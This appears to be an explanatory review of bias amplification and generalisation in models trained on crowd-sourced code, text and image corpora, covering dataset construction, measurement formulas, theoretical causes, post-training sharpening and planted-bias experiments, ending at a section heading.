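# Bias amplification in models trained on crowd-sourced data, and how well those models generalise

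## Crowd-sourced corpora and the measurement of bias amplification

Bias amplification occurs when a machine-learning model's output is more skewed than the data it learned from. For example, if women are the cooks in two thirds of a dataset's cooking photographs, a model trained on that dataset might identify the cook as a woman five times out of six. Researchers first measured the effect in image recognition in 2017, and have since looked for it in models that generate text and images and complete code.

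Many of these models learn from crowd-sourced corpora, which are training datasets assembled from the contributions of many people who did not coordinate. Contributors include programmers who upload projects to the code-sharing site GitHub, shops that caption their product photographs, and people who argue on forums. None of them were trying to represent the world proportionally, so the data contain biases, or systematic skews of any kind. Some are social, such as women rarely appearing as engineers, and some are technical, such as an insecure coding pattern appearing more often than the safe one. People who train models on such data want to know whether the model will exaggerate these skews and whether it will still work on different kinds of data.

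### How the corpora are built

The Stack is the standard open corpus of code. To build it, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) took the names of about 221 million repositories (project folders, each with its history of changes) from a public log of GitHub activity and downloaded 137 million of them. These held 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct. The team then kept files that appeared in at least one repository with a permissive licence, which allows reuse with few conditions. This rule excluded most of GitHub, because their software found no licence in 82% of repositories.

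The second version of The Stack includes a wider range of files. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, started from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and took the latest revision of the main branch of each GitHub repository in it. They included files without a licence as well as permissively licensed ones, and removed machine-generated files and embedded data. Developers still use The Stack v2 to train new models. Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues (2026), in *CodeGraph*, describe Stack-Edu, a subset of about 167 million files in 15 languages that a trained classifier picked for their teaching value. Stack-Edu supplies the code in the training data of the open language model Olmo 3.

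For text, the best-documented example is Dolma, which Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) released so that outsiders could study how training data shape a model. It holds about three trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Roughly 81% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 13% from GitHub. Reddit contributes 89 billion tokens, about twenty times as many as Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, which together contribute 4.3 billion. Web pages still dominate the successor, Dolma 3 Mix, which is 76.1% Common Crawl, 13.6% academic PDFs and 6.9% code, according to *Olmo 3* (2025).

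LAION-5B does the same for captioned images. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl for images with alt text, the description that a screen reader speaks aloud or a browser shows when the image fails to load. They scored each pair with CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text matches an image, and discarded pairs below a cut-off. This removed around 90% of 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion with English text.

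In older image datasets, crowd workers instead look at each picture and write down what is in it. These datasets have cleaner labels but are far smaller. Schuhmann and colleagues count about 330,000 examples in MS-COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. Both the choice of pictures and the annotators' judgement can skew such a dataset. The gender that studies report for people in these images is usually the gender an annotator perceived.

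### Where the skew comes from

Part of the bias in these corpora comes from who contributes and whose work the filters keep. The Stack contains code from public repositories, so it leaves out private company code. Dolma is English-only by design, and its language filter removed 61.7% of the web data by size. A quality filter can also unintentionally favour some people's writing over others'. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on the filter behind GPT-3's training data, which was more likely to rate school writing as high quality if it came from wealthier, urban and larger schools.

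Hong and colleagues studied the CLIP filter rather than LAION itself. They ran the filter over 12.8 million pairs from DataComp, a benchmark whose web images were collected in a similar way, and kept the 30% of pairs that matched best. Pairs with English captions passed 48% of the time. Among some 11,000 images with a single detectable face, those that Amazon's face software labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The software's labels are imperfect, and the sample is small next to the billions of pairs in datasets like LAION. Still, a gap that widens this much before training complicates later studies, because a model that copied the filtered data exactly would appear to amplify bias when compared with the unfiltered web.

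Popularity strongly affects which code ends up in training data. The training data for the largest StarCoder2 model, which Lozhkov and colleagues built from The Stack v2, include 56 million Python files and 0.43 million files in Julia, a language for scientific computing, a ratio of about 130 to one. Some of this gap reflects what people write, but the builders' selection rules also favour popular languages and libraries. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) reports that the developers of the first StarCoder model kept languages that either had more than 500 megabytes of data or ranked in the top 50 of a popularity index. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues gathered documentation starting from a list of the most popular libraries, the packages of ready-made code that other programs call on, so a niche library's documentation was less likely to be included, however good it was.

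Programmers routinely copy whole projects (a "fork") or paste single files into their own work. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, cites an earlier finding that 70% of GitHub files are clones. Dataset builders can remove exact copies easily. To remove near-copies, they break each file into short fragments, estimate what fraction of fragments two files share, group the files that overlap heavily and keep one from each group. Kocetkov and colleagues set the threshold for this shared fraction at 0.85 and found that 38.6% of the permissively licensed files were near-duplicates of others. Lozhkov and colleagues lowered it to 0.7 and, within a group, preferred the file from the repository with more stars (a GitHub user's mark of approval) and forks.

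Image datasets also contain duplicates. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate that LAION-5B contains 700 million duplicate images.

Deduplication affects measurements of bias amplification because it changes how often a pattern appears in the training data. A flawed function that ten thousand projects have copied may remain in only one file after deduplication. Counting it on GitHub would then give a much higher baseline than counting it in the training set, so two researchers could disagree about whether the model amplified it.

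Copied code can also keep a bug after the original has been fixed. Suppose project B copies a file from project A, and A later fixes a bug in it but B does not. A corpus that takes the latest revision of every project will then contain both A's repaired file and B's broken one, and both count as current. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured how often this happens by matching The Stack v2 against World of Code, a research database that tracks file versions across nearly all public repositories. In a random 1-in-128 sample of file versions, 17.3% had a newer version somewhere. Of those outdated versions, 17.3% (the match is a coincidence) had been superseded by a change whose description marked it as a fix. Together, these figures imply that about 3% of the corpus is code with known bugs that have already been fixed in a newer version.

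The smaller, heavily deduplicated edition does better, but 10.2% of its file versions were still outdated, and fixes accounted for 14.4% of those. Jahanshahi and Mockus also searched every file in that edition and found 19,944 whose newer versions fix publicly catalogued security vulnerabilities. Half of all the updates in the study dated from June 2020 or earlier, years before the corpus came out in 2024, so the corpus could have included many of them.

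These figures are estimates, because the method recognises a fix by words such as "bug", "error" or "patch" in the programmer's note. When the two researchers checked 20 such changes by hand, three were not clearly fixes. The method also misses fixes whose notes contain no such words. The researchers suggest that the 58% of files nobody has ever modified are probably low in quality, because working code gets revised, but they present this as an untested inference.

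Newer corpora may make the problem worse. Some now include every past version of every file to teach models how code changes. Chopra, of GitLab, found that a typical repository's history holds the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. A widely used deduplication script cuts this to about two, but it ignores dates when choosing which version to keep, and it kept the current version of only 40% to 52% of files. Sorting the versions newest first raised that to 94%. The Stack v2 avoids this problem because it took one revision per repository.

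### Reproduction, amplification and dampening

A model trained on a skewed corpus reproduces the bias if its output is as skewed as the training data, amplifies it if the output is more skewed, and dampens it if the output is less skewed. The output must be compared with the relevant part of the training data. For example, a model's pictures of engineers should be compared with the training pictures of engineers, not with the whole web or the national workforce.

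A model can do harm without amplifying the bias in its data. If three in ten database queries in a corpus are open to attack, and so are three in ten of the model's queries, the model has amplified nothing, but people are still shipping insecure software. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) illustrate this in *Directional Bias Amplification* with COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Its bias amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off for rating someone high risk. Yet at every realistic cut-off, among people who did not go on to reoffend, the share rated high risk differed widely between the two racial groups they compared. The labels used for predicting reoffending typically come from arrest records, which have their own biases, and a model that faithfully matches those records reproduces those biases.

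Comparing a model's bias with the bias in its training data is a way to locate a cause. Bias that the model merely reproduces probably comes from the corpus, while amplification means that something in the model, its training or the way it turns scores into answers has also contributed.

### The 2017 measurement

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, put the first numbers on this. They used imSitu, a collection of about 125,000 web images in which annotators have recorded an activity and who or what fills each role in it. For a picture of cooking, one of those roles is the agent, the person doing the cooking. Leaving out activities that do not centre on people reduced the set to 212 verbs and about 60,000 images. For each verb they calculated a bias score:

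b(verb, man) = c(verb, man) / [c(verb, man) + c(verb, woman)]

Here c is the number of images in which a man, or a woman, is the agent. A score of 0.5 means the genders are balanced. In the training images, nearly 47% of verbs leaned towards one gender with a score of at least 0.7.

Next they took a model that scores the activity and the role-fillers jointly, so it can use the tendency of some nouns to go with some verbs. They had it label images it had not trained on, and computed the same scores from its predictions. In the training set, the agent was a man in 33% of cooking images and a woman in the rest. In the predictions, the men's share was 16%. (The paper's abstract describes this result as a rise from 33% to 68%. Those figures are roughly the gaps between women's and men's shares in the training set and in the predictions.) The men's share fell from 40% to 12% for "serving" and rose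 from 88% to 100% for "tuning".

Zhao and colleagues measured amplification across the whole dataset by taking the gender each verb favoured in training, subtracting that gender's training score from its predicted score, and averaging the differences. The average was 0.050, or five percentage points, on the development images and 0.042 on a separate test set. Verbs with a training score above 0.7 averaged 0.072. The paper also proposes a correction algorithm, which is covered later with the other remedies.

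The finding is real but narrower than its reputation. Only 45.75% of the verbs showed amplification, so the typical verb did not become more biased. The model was also weak, naming the activity and filling a role correctly only about 24% of the time. Amplification in a labelling task consists of errors, so a model that labelled every image correctly would match the true proportions and score zero, while one that is usually wrong can make many errors in the same direction.

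Wang and Russakovsky found a more specific weakness when they reanalysed the predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released for MS-COCO, the second dataset in the 2017 study. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they adjusted only the cut-off so that the overall rate was correct, amplification fell from the reported 0.040 to 0.001. Nearly all of the effect on that dataset had come from the choice of cut-off between "man" and "woman", which is a much more superficial fault than a learned stereotype about keyboards.

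### Two measures

For generated pictures or text, a simple measure asks how far each side is from an even split:

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

Bias amplification can be measured as |G − 50| − |T − 50|, where G is one group's percentage in the generated output and T is its percentage in the matching training data. A positive value means the model amplifies the bias in its training data, zero means it reproduces that bias, and a negative value means it dampens it. For cooking, men make up 33% of the training data and 16% of the output, so the amplification is 34 − 17 = 17 percentage points.

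Distance from balance is easy to calculate, but it has three limitations. It works only for two groups. It ignores direction, so a model that turned a 70% male profession into a 30% male one would score zero. It also assumes that 50% is the natural reference point, which fails when one group is more common throughout the data. MS-COCO, for example, has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of its oven pictures but 71% of its pictures overall, so they are underrepresented around ovens. The model of Zhao and colleagues cut their share of oven pictures by a further ten points, to 46%. This strengthened the link between women and ovens, but distance from balance gives a score of −2 (4 − 6), which indicates slight dampening, and the 2017 measure also gives a negative value.

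Wang and Russakovsky designed their directional measure to fix this:

BiasAmp = 1 / (|A| × |T|) × Σ [ y × Δ + (1 − y) × (−Δ) ]

A is the set of groups, such as women and men, and |A| is the number of groups. T here is the set of labels the model can assign, not the percentage T above, and |T| is the number of labels. Σ sums the bracketed term over every pairing of a group with a label.

The symbol y indicates the direction of the association in the training data. It is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance, meaning P(group and label) > P(group) × P(label), and 0 otherwise. Because the test accounts for how common each group is, it gives the correct direction for the ovens.

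Δ is the change that the model makes. To test whether a person's group influences the label (A → T), Δ is the share of the group that receives the label from the model, minus the share that has it in the data. To test whether the label influences the model's guess about the group (T → A), Δ is the share of cases with that label that the model assigns to the group, minus the share that belong to it. The second half of the bracket flips the sign of Δ for groups that the data under-represent, so that reducing their representation further also counts as amplification.

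For example, 60% of one group and 40% of another might have a label in the data, while the model gives it to 70% of the first group and 30% of the second.

- For the first group the association is positive, so y = 1. Δ = 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, and the bracket is 0.10.
- For the second group y = 0. Δ = 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, and the flipped sign makes the bracket 0.10 again.
- The sum is 0.20. Dividing by 2 × 1 gives an amplification of 0.10.

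The size of the groups does not affect this result. If the model had stayed at 60% and 40%, the score would be zero. At 55% and 45%, it would be −0.05, which indicates dampening.

Wang and Russakovsky trained a model to recognise objects and gender in MS-COCO images, then covered the people, first partly and then fully. The 2017 measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if hiding a person's gender made the model more biased. Scoring the two directions separately shows that the rise came from the gender predictions. Amplification from objects to gender nearly doubled, from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model had to predict the gender of a covered person from the surroundings. Amplification from gender to objects went from about zero to slightly negative.

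However, no formula specifies which baseline to use, and for generated text that choice can determine whether a model appears to amplify bias. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in blanks in sentences about occupations, and scored the same output against several baselines (in the T → A direction, from occupation to pronoun). Amplification was 0.137 relative to an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to the counts in English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.125 relative to US labour statistics. Only the Wikipedia figure measures amplification in the sense used here, and it covers only part of the training data.

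Chance also affects measured amplification. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can reach the same accuracy with noticeably different amplification, so a score from a single run means little. Wang and Russakovsky looked through 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 gave no error bars.

### Generalisation and spurious features

The comparisons so far are between a model and data like its training data. Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume that their evaluation images follow the same distribution as the training images. Generalisation is the broader question of how well a model performs on data it was not trained on, especially data of a different kind. A difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called a distribution shift. This occurs when a model trained on Python is used to write Julia, or when a model trained on images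 of American kitchens is applied to images of Indian ones.

Amplification and poor generalisation can both come from a spurious feature, a property that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no causal connection with it. Wang and Russakovsky's toy dataset shows how. It has 40 women, of whom 30 are painting, and 40 men, of whom 10 are. A model that used only gender, and not cues such as brushes and easels, would predict "painting" for every woman and for no man. It would be right 60 times out of 80, or 75%. It would also amplify the bias, because the share labelled as painting would rise from 75% to 100% for women and fall from 25% to 0% for men, a directional score of 0.25. On a new set of photographs with the proportions reversed, so that most of the painters were men, its accuracy would drop to 25%.

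A model can amplify bias even when it generalises well. If the new photographs come from another country and another decade but women still do three quarters of the painting, the model keeps its 75% accuracy and amplifies bias exactly as much as before, so it would pass a test of generalisation. The misplaced cut-off in MS-COCO also causes amplification, without any spurious feature.

Conversely, a model can generalise poorly without amplifying bias. Suppose the model still uses only gender but guesses at random, predicting "painting" for 75% of women and 25% of men. On data like its training set, its predictions match the training proportions, so its expected amplification is zero and an audit for amplification would find nothing wrong. It is right 62.5% of the time on such data, but only 37.5% of the time on the reversed photographs.

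## Theory: why a model can be more biased than its data

Bias amplification is puzzling because standard training pushes a model towards the proportions in its data. A language model gives every token a probability of coming next. Training lowers a penalty called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the corpus. This penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the data's proportions. Suppose a phrase continues with "she" two thirds of the time and with "he" one third. A model that gives "she" a probability of two thirds has an average penalty of 0.637. At 80% the penalty rises to 0.685, and at 100% it is infinite, because the model gives "he" a probability of zero.

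Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) prove in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that a model's excess penalty limits how much it can amplify bias. The rate at which two independent answers to the same prompt match differs between the model and the data by at most the square root of that excess, so the limit shrinks to zero as the excess does. The model at 80% has an excess of 0.049, so the gap can be at most 0.22. The actual gap is 0.12, since two of its answers match 68% of the time, against 56% in the data.

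This guarantee covers only the model's probabilities, so the rule that turns them into output can still amplify a bias. It is also useful only when the model's penalty is close to the lowest possible, which may not happen if data, model size or training time is limited. Even a model with an excellent average penalty can give very inaccurate probabilities for rare phrases, because they barely affect the average. Finally, post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often replaces cross-entropy with a different goal.

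### Choosing the likeliest answer

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the simplest example. A dataset contains pictures of women who work in healthcare. Two thirds of them are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. The most accurate classifier answers "nurse" every time and is right 67% of the time. A model that samples, answering "nurse" at random for two thirds of the pictures, keeps the ratio but is right only 56% of the time. Both models may have learned the same correct probabilities, in which case the amplification from 67% nurses to 100% comes entirely from how the classifier chooses an answer from those probabilities.

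Real pictures usually contain some clues. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out what happens when the clues are helpful but imperfect. They assume two classes whose features follow bell curves of the same width, independently of one another within each class. If the majority class has a share p, the most accurate classifier predicts it with this frequency:

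1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

D is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When two thirds of the pictures show nurses, the classifier predicts "nurse" for 92% of them all if D is 0.5, 78% if D is 1 and 69% if D is 2. The classifier relies less on the overall ratio when the features separate the classes better. This part of the bias disappears if the classes are equally common. Otherwise, Leino and colleagues call it unavoidable, because any correction to these predictions would make them less accurate.

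Language models can also choose something between sampling and always taking the likeliest answer. The usual control is the temperature, T. With two possible answers, sampling at temperature T turns a share p into:

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 1 the share stays the same. At T = 0.5 the formula squares the odds, so odds of two to one become four to one, and a share of two thirds becomes 80%. As T approaches zero, the larger share approaches 100%.

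| Majority share in the model's probabilities | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 100% |
| 67% | 59% | 67% | 80% | 94% | 100% |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The formula is exact when the outcome depends on a single token, such as "he" or "she". When several wordings express the same outcome, a low temperature can reverse a bias. Suppose a model continues a sentence with "man" 40% of the time, "woman" 30% and "lady" 30%. The model refers to a woman 60% of the time, but "man" is the most likely single word, so a program that always picks the most likely word will always write "man". In longer texts, temperature acts on every token, and its effect on the overall proportions is hard to know without measuring it. A later section covers such measurements for gender.

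Taori and Hashimoto give a name to the property that the sampler has and the most accurate classifier lacks. A training method is consistently calibrated if the models it produces are, on average, about as biased as their training data:

| E[φ(x, y) − φ(x, f(x))] | ≤ δ

In this condition, x is an input, y is its label in the data, f(x) is the trained model's label, and φ is any chosen measure of bias. E is the average over inputs, training sets and training runs, and δ is the largest error allowed. If φ is 1 for "nurse" and 0 for "doctor", the sampler's error is zero and the always-"nurse" classifier's error is one third. The condition must hold for every possible labelling of the same inputs, because otherwise the always-"nurse" classifier would pass on a dataset containing only nurses.

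If a model's probabilities are within δ of the data's, sampling from them meets this condition for any measure of bias that runs from 0 to 1. (Taori and Hashimoto also use the condition to bound how far bias can grow when models retrain on their own output, which a later section covers.) Taking the most likely answer does not guarantee this, though it does not always amplify bias. Taori and Hashimoto cite earlier work suggesting that classifiers which fit every training label perfectly tend to reproduce the training proportions on new inputs. For example, a classifier that copied the label of the most similar training picture would answer "nurse" about two thirds of the time without sampling.

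This mechanism requires only that the model is uncertain and that its output rule favours likely answers, so it applies to language models. If a coding model gives an insecure pattern a 60% probability and the safe one 40%, a tool that always picks the most likely completion will write the insecure pattern every time.

### Weak features and scarce data

Amplification can also arise when the classes are equally common. A dataset might have as many pictures of nurses as of doctors, with one reliable clue for each job and hundreds of background details that are each slightly more common in the pictures of nurses. The best classifier gives these details very little weight. A classifier that gives them too much weight will mistake a doctor for a nurse whenever enough of them appear together, and no comparable set of details causes the opposite mistake.

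Leino and colleagues found in simulations that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, overweights weak features when training examples are scarce. In one synthetic dataset, the two classes were equally common and had one strong feature each, but 1,000 weak features all leaned towards the same class. A simple linear classifier predicted that class 74% of the time. In related simulations, the bias grew with the number of weak features and shrank with more training data. Some training methods other than stochastic gradient descent, the usual variant, produced smaller or less consistent bias. They did not prove that gradient descent must overweight weak features.

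The effect was smaller on real images. A deep network that classified equal numbers of bird and frog images over-predicted one class by 1.8 percentage points. Another, which predicted whether annotators had labelled a celebrity's face "attractive", over-predicted the larger class by 7.7 points, although that class made up only 50.4% of the data. Removing the weak features from the second network's final layer cut the excess to 0.2 points without reducing accuracy, which is good evidence that those features caused it. But the share of features that lean towards a class is a poor guide to how much a model will over-predict it. In a prostate cancer dataset, only 44.4% of features leaned towards the slightly larger class, yet the classifier over-predicted that class by 47.3 points.

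A language model also ends in a linear layer that turns features into a score for each token. Even trillions of training tokens may include few examples of a niche library, so the same problem could plausibly occur in language models. Leino and colleagues did not test this, and their theory covers only a choice between two classes.

Scarce data do not always push a language model towards the commonest answers. Skobelev and colleagues divide the rate at which a model's answers coincide by the rate in the data, and call the result R. A value above 1 means the model repeats itself too much, and a value below 1 means it is too varied. For a single next token, the average of R over many training runs is:

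1 + (V + ‖b‖² + 2p·b) / C

V is the variation in the model's probabilities between runs, b is their average error, p is the true probabilities and C is the rate at which answers coincide in the data. V and ‖b‖² are never negative, so they can only increase repetition. The last term can be negative, which reduces it. For example, a model that has learned nothing and gives "she" and "he" 50% each has an R of 0.9 on the two-thirds example, so it dampens the bias.

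Skobelev and colleagues tested four small chat models on programming problems, using solutions people had submitted to online coding sites. Before further training, the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones, with typical values of R from 0.74 to 1.64. Further training on the human solutions moved all four closer to 1. The researchers also trained the models to answer opinion surveys as particular groups of people would. With more than about 3,000 examples, the typical R was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. But a little training could move R away from 1, as when one model that began close to 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

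These results suggest that a lack of variety is not inherent in language models, and that enough data from the right population can correct it. But R measures only variety and, like distance from balance, does not depend on which group is in the majority.

### Model size, regularisation and training time

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, studied how a model's size and training affect two groups of people in the same dataset. They use "amplification" differently from the rest of the field. They train one joint model on both groups and a separate model on each, then compare the gaps in error between the groups:

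amplification = (gap in error under the joint model) / (gap in error under the separate models)

A ratio above 1 means that training on the groups together widened the gap. The ratio measures unequal accuracy, which is different from skewed output. If a model mistakes as many nurses for doctors as doctors for nurses, its output has the right proportions even if it makes many errors.

The models use ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is a form of regularisation, a restriction that keeps a model simple. Subramonian and colleagues vary the model's size by passing the features through a random matrix, which leaves m adjustable parameters and gives a crude version of a neural network. Groups can differ in the spread of their features, the amount of noise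 in their labels and the true relationship between features and labels.

The theorems split each group's expected error on new data into two parts, one from systematic misfit and one from sensitivity to noise. They apply when the numbers of examples, features and parameters are all large and grow in fixed proportion. The formulas have no simple closed form, but a computer can solve them, and their predictions closely matched simulations.

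In theory, amplification can occur even when the groups are the same size. Suppose there is one feature, and the label equals the feature in group 1 and twice the feature in group 2. The feature's variance is 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. With unlimited data, separate models would make no errors. A joint model must use a single multiplier for both groups. The multiplier with the lowest total error is 4/3, which is closer to group 1's because that group's feature varies more. The average squared error is then 0.22 for group 1 and 0.44 for group 2. Adding equal numbers of people to both groups would not change these errors.

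Model size matters most near the point where a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example, including the noise. Errors rise sharply there. With 10,000 examples split equally between the groups, each group's separate model reaches this point at 5,000 parameters and the joint model at 10,000. If the data have more features than examples, the theory predicts dampening near 5,000 parameters, where the separate models' gap is unusually large, and amplification near 10,000. For still larger models, the ratio levels off above 1.

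Stopping training early has much the same effect as a large penalty λ. In the cases Subramonian and colleagues examined, the ratio stayed near 1 under a large penalty or short training, but the joint and separate models had all barely learned anything. Generally, with longer training, models with more parameters than examples amplified the gap and smaller models reduced it. The best stopping point therefore depends on the size of the model.

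Some gaps in error between groups remain however large the model becomes. Subramonian and colleagues considered a minority group with extra features that do not vary in the majority. A model can learn how those features relate to the label only from the minority's examples, and adding parameters does not add more of them. In some cases, the minority's error levelled off above the majority's as the model grew.

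Joint training can also help the disadvantaged group. In one test, researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A neural network trained on both colours had a much smaller gap in error between them than separate networks trained on each colour, because it could apply what it learned from the cleaner red examples to the green ones.

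Training time also matters when one group is much smaller. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved that if the minority contributes little to the total error, almost any training step that reduces the total also reduces the majority's error. In unlucky cases, training first reaches a "stereotypical" model, which fits only the majority. The steps then become tiny, and closing most of the remaining distance takes a long time. When the researchers kept only 1% of one class in an image dataset, their smallest network took 450% longer to reach 90% accuracy on that class than to reach 90% overall. Their largest took 145% longer.

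Bachoc and colleagues therefore recommend larger networks and longer training, which seems to contradict the finding that large models amplify gaps as training continues. But Bachoc and colleagues mostly tracked accuracy on the training examples, while Subramonian and colleagues calculated errors on new data. A large network can memorise its few minority examples and still do badly on new ones. The next section covers experiments on images that test the effects of size and training time directly.

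The ridge-regression thresholds may not hold for large language models. The theory assumes normally distributed data and a linear model, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear networks may amplify bias in other ways. Language models also tend to see most of their text only a few times, so results about hundreds of passes over a small dataset do not transfer directly. The broader conclusion that a bigger model cannot make up for missing information about a minority is more likely to hold.

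### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Post-training can amplify a bias even if the base model matched its corpus perfectly. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn more reward. If the only goal is to maximise reward, the best strategy is to always give the highest-scoring answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that a 51% to 49% preference among people would then become 100% to 0% in the model's answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes a similar argument, and notes that the problem would remain even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

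Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In theory, the best possible model then gives an answer y this probability:

P(y) ∝ P_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The starting model's bias and the raters' preference multiply. Suppose the starting model writes "she" two thirds of the time, and raters prefer the "she" version by 51% to 49%. The share of "she" rises to 68% at β = 1 and to 75% at β = 0.1. If the raters prefer "he" by the same margin, the share of "she" falls, so preference training can also reduce a bias. If the raters have no preference, the starting model's proportions stay the same.

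Raters may not be neutral, however. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability. The paper represents this preference for typical text by adding α times the logarithm of the base model's probability to the reward. Among equally good answers, the formula above then raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 1 / (1 + α/β). If α equals β, the effective temperature is 0.5, and two thirds becomes 80%. The estimates of α are positive, at 0.57 and 0.65 for two base models, but its effect in practice depends on how a developer scales the reward and sets β.

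For mathematics and code, developers often use a simpler reward, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that if training could reward every correct answer, each answer's probability would rise in proportion to its original value. The paper calls this a bias towards likely answers, but it leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers unchanged. The ratio shifts because training uses only a sample of answers. Suppose 70% of a model's working programs use an insecure pattern and 30% use a safe one, and the tests do not check security. A sample of four working programs has a 24% chance of containing no safe ones, but less than a 1% chance of containing no insecure ones. Training is therefore far more likely to reward only the insecure pattern than only the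 safe one.

A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model can make bias amplification worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the ideal distribution, in which every answer is correct and the correct answers keep their starting proportions. When the penalty's weight, β, is small, even a slight gain in the share of correct answers outweighs the penalty, so training tends to settle on a narrow set of answers that are reliably correct.

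Recent experiments support the idea that post-training sharpens a model's existing preferences. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 4 31B over 128 attempts at each task. The base model's success rates varied widely between tasks, while the post-trained model solved most tasks either every time or never. The pattern appeared in every model family studied, though its strength varied. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that sharpening dominates reinforcement learning in post-training.

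Researchers disagree about how post-training changes the probabilities of wrong answers. Gai and colleagues' theory predicts that it spreads probability more evenly among them, whereas *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* cites evidence that it also raises the probability of the wrong answers a base model already preferred. These studies measure success at tasks, so they do not show how much post-training amplifies a social bias or an insecure coding habit.

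The effect also varies between tasks and models. Skobelev and colleagues cite a study in which training on human feedback made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of responses to general instructions. Where sharpening occurs, sampling no longer recovers the proportions in the corpus. Sampling at T = 1 reproduces the post-trained model's probabilities, which may already be more skewed than the data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that repeated answers from such models are a poor substitute for a survey sample, even when the models can describe the right distribution in words.

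## Experiments that plant a bias in image data

It is hard to tell why a model trained on ordinary photographs amplifies a bias. A model that labels too many people in kitchens as women might be responding to the oven, an apron or something that nobody labelled. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* by planting a bias of known strength in sets of small images and then changing one condition at a time.

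### Inverted images as an artificial group

The researchers used Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories. In most of the experiments, they randomly labelled half of a dataset's categories positive and the other half negative, and trained a network to tell the two classes apart. They also inverted some images, as in a photographic negative, which created two artificial groups, inverted and not inverted.

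They correlated group with class by inverting positive images at a rate of 1/2 − ε and negative images at a rate of 1/2 + ε. The strength of the bias is the difference between these rates, 2ε. At ε = 0, inversion gives no information about the class, and at ε = 0.5 it fully predicts the class. At ε = 0.3, 80% of the normal images are positive and 80% of the inverted ones are negative.

This design removes several confounds. Inversion is random within each class, so no unlabelled object can appear more often with one group than the other. Nobody has to judge a person's gender from a picture, and the training and test images have the same bias. Averaging over 20 random divisions of the categories keeps any single division from determining the results. Inversion is also easy to detect. A network that Hall and colleagues trained to detect it was correct on 100% of Fashion MNIST test images and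 96% of CIFAR-100 test images.

They scored the networks with the directional measure, from group to class. If a network treats the two classes alike, the score in this design reduces to:

amplification = (1/2 − ε) × (error rate on exceptions) − (1/2 + ε) × (error rate on typical images)

Typical images follow the planted pattern and exceptions break it. At ε = 0.3, 80% of images are typical and 20% are exceptions, so a network that gets 10% of each kind wrong scores 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. Equal error rates therefore dampen the bias. The network amplifies it only if its error rate on exceptions is more than four times its rate on typical images. A network that uses only inversion to classify images gets every exception wrong and scores 0.20, the highest possible value at that ε.

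### Amount of bias, model size and training data

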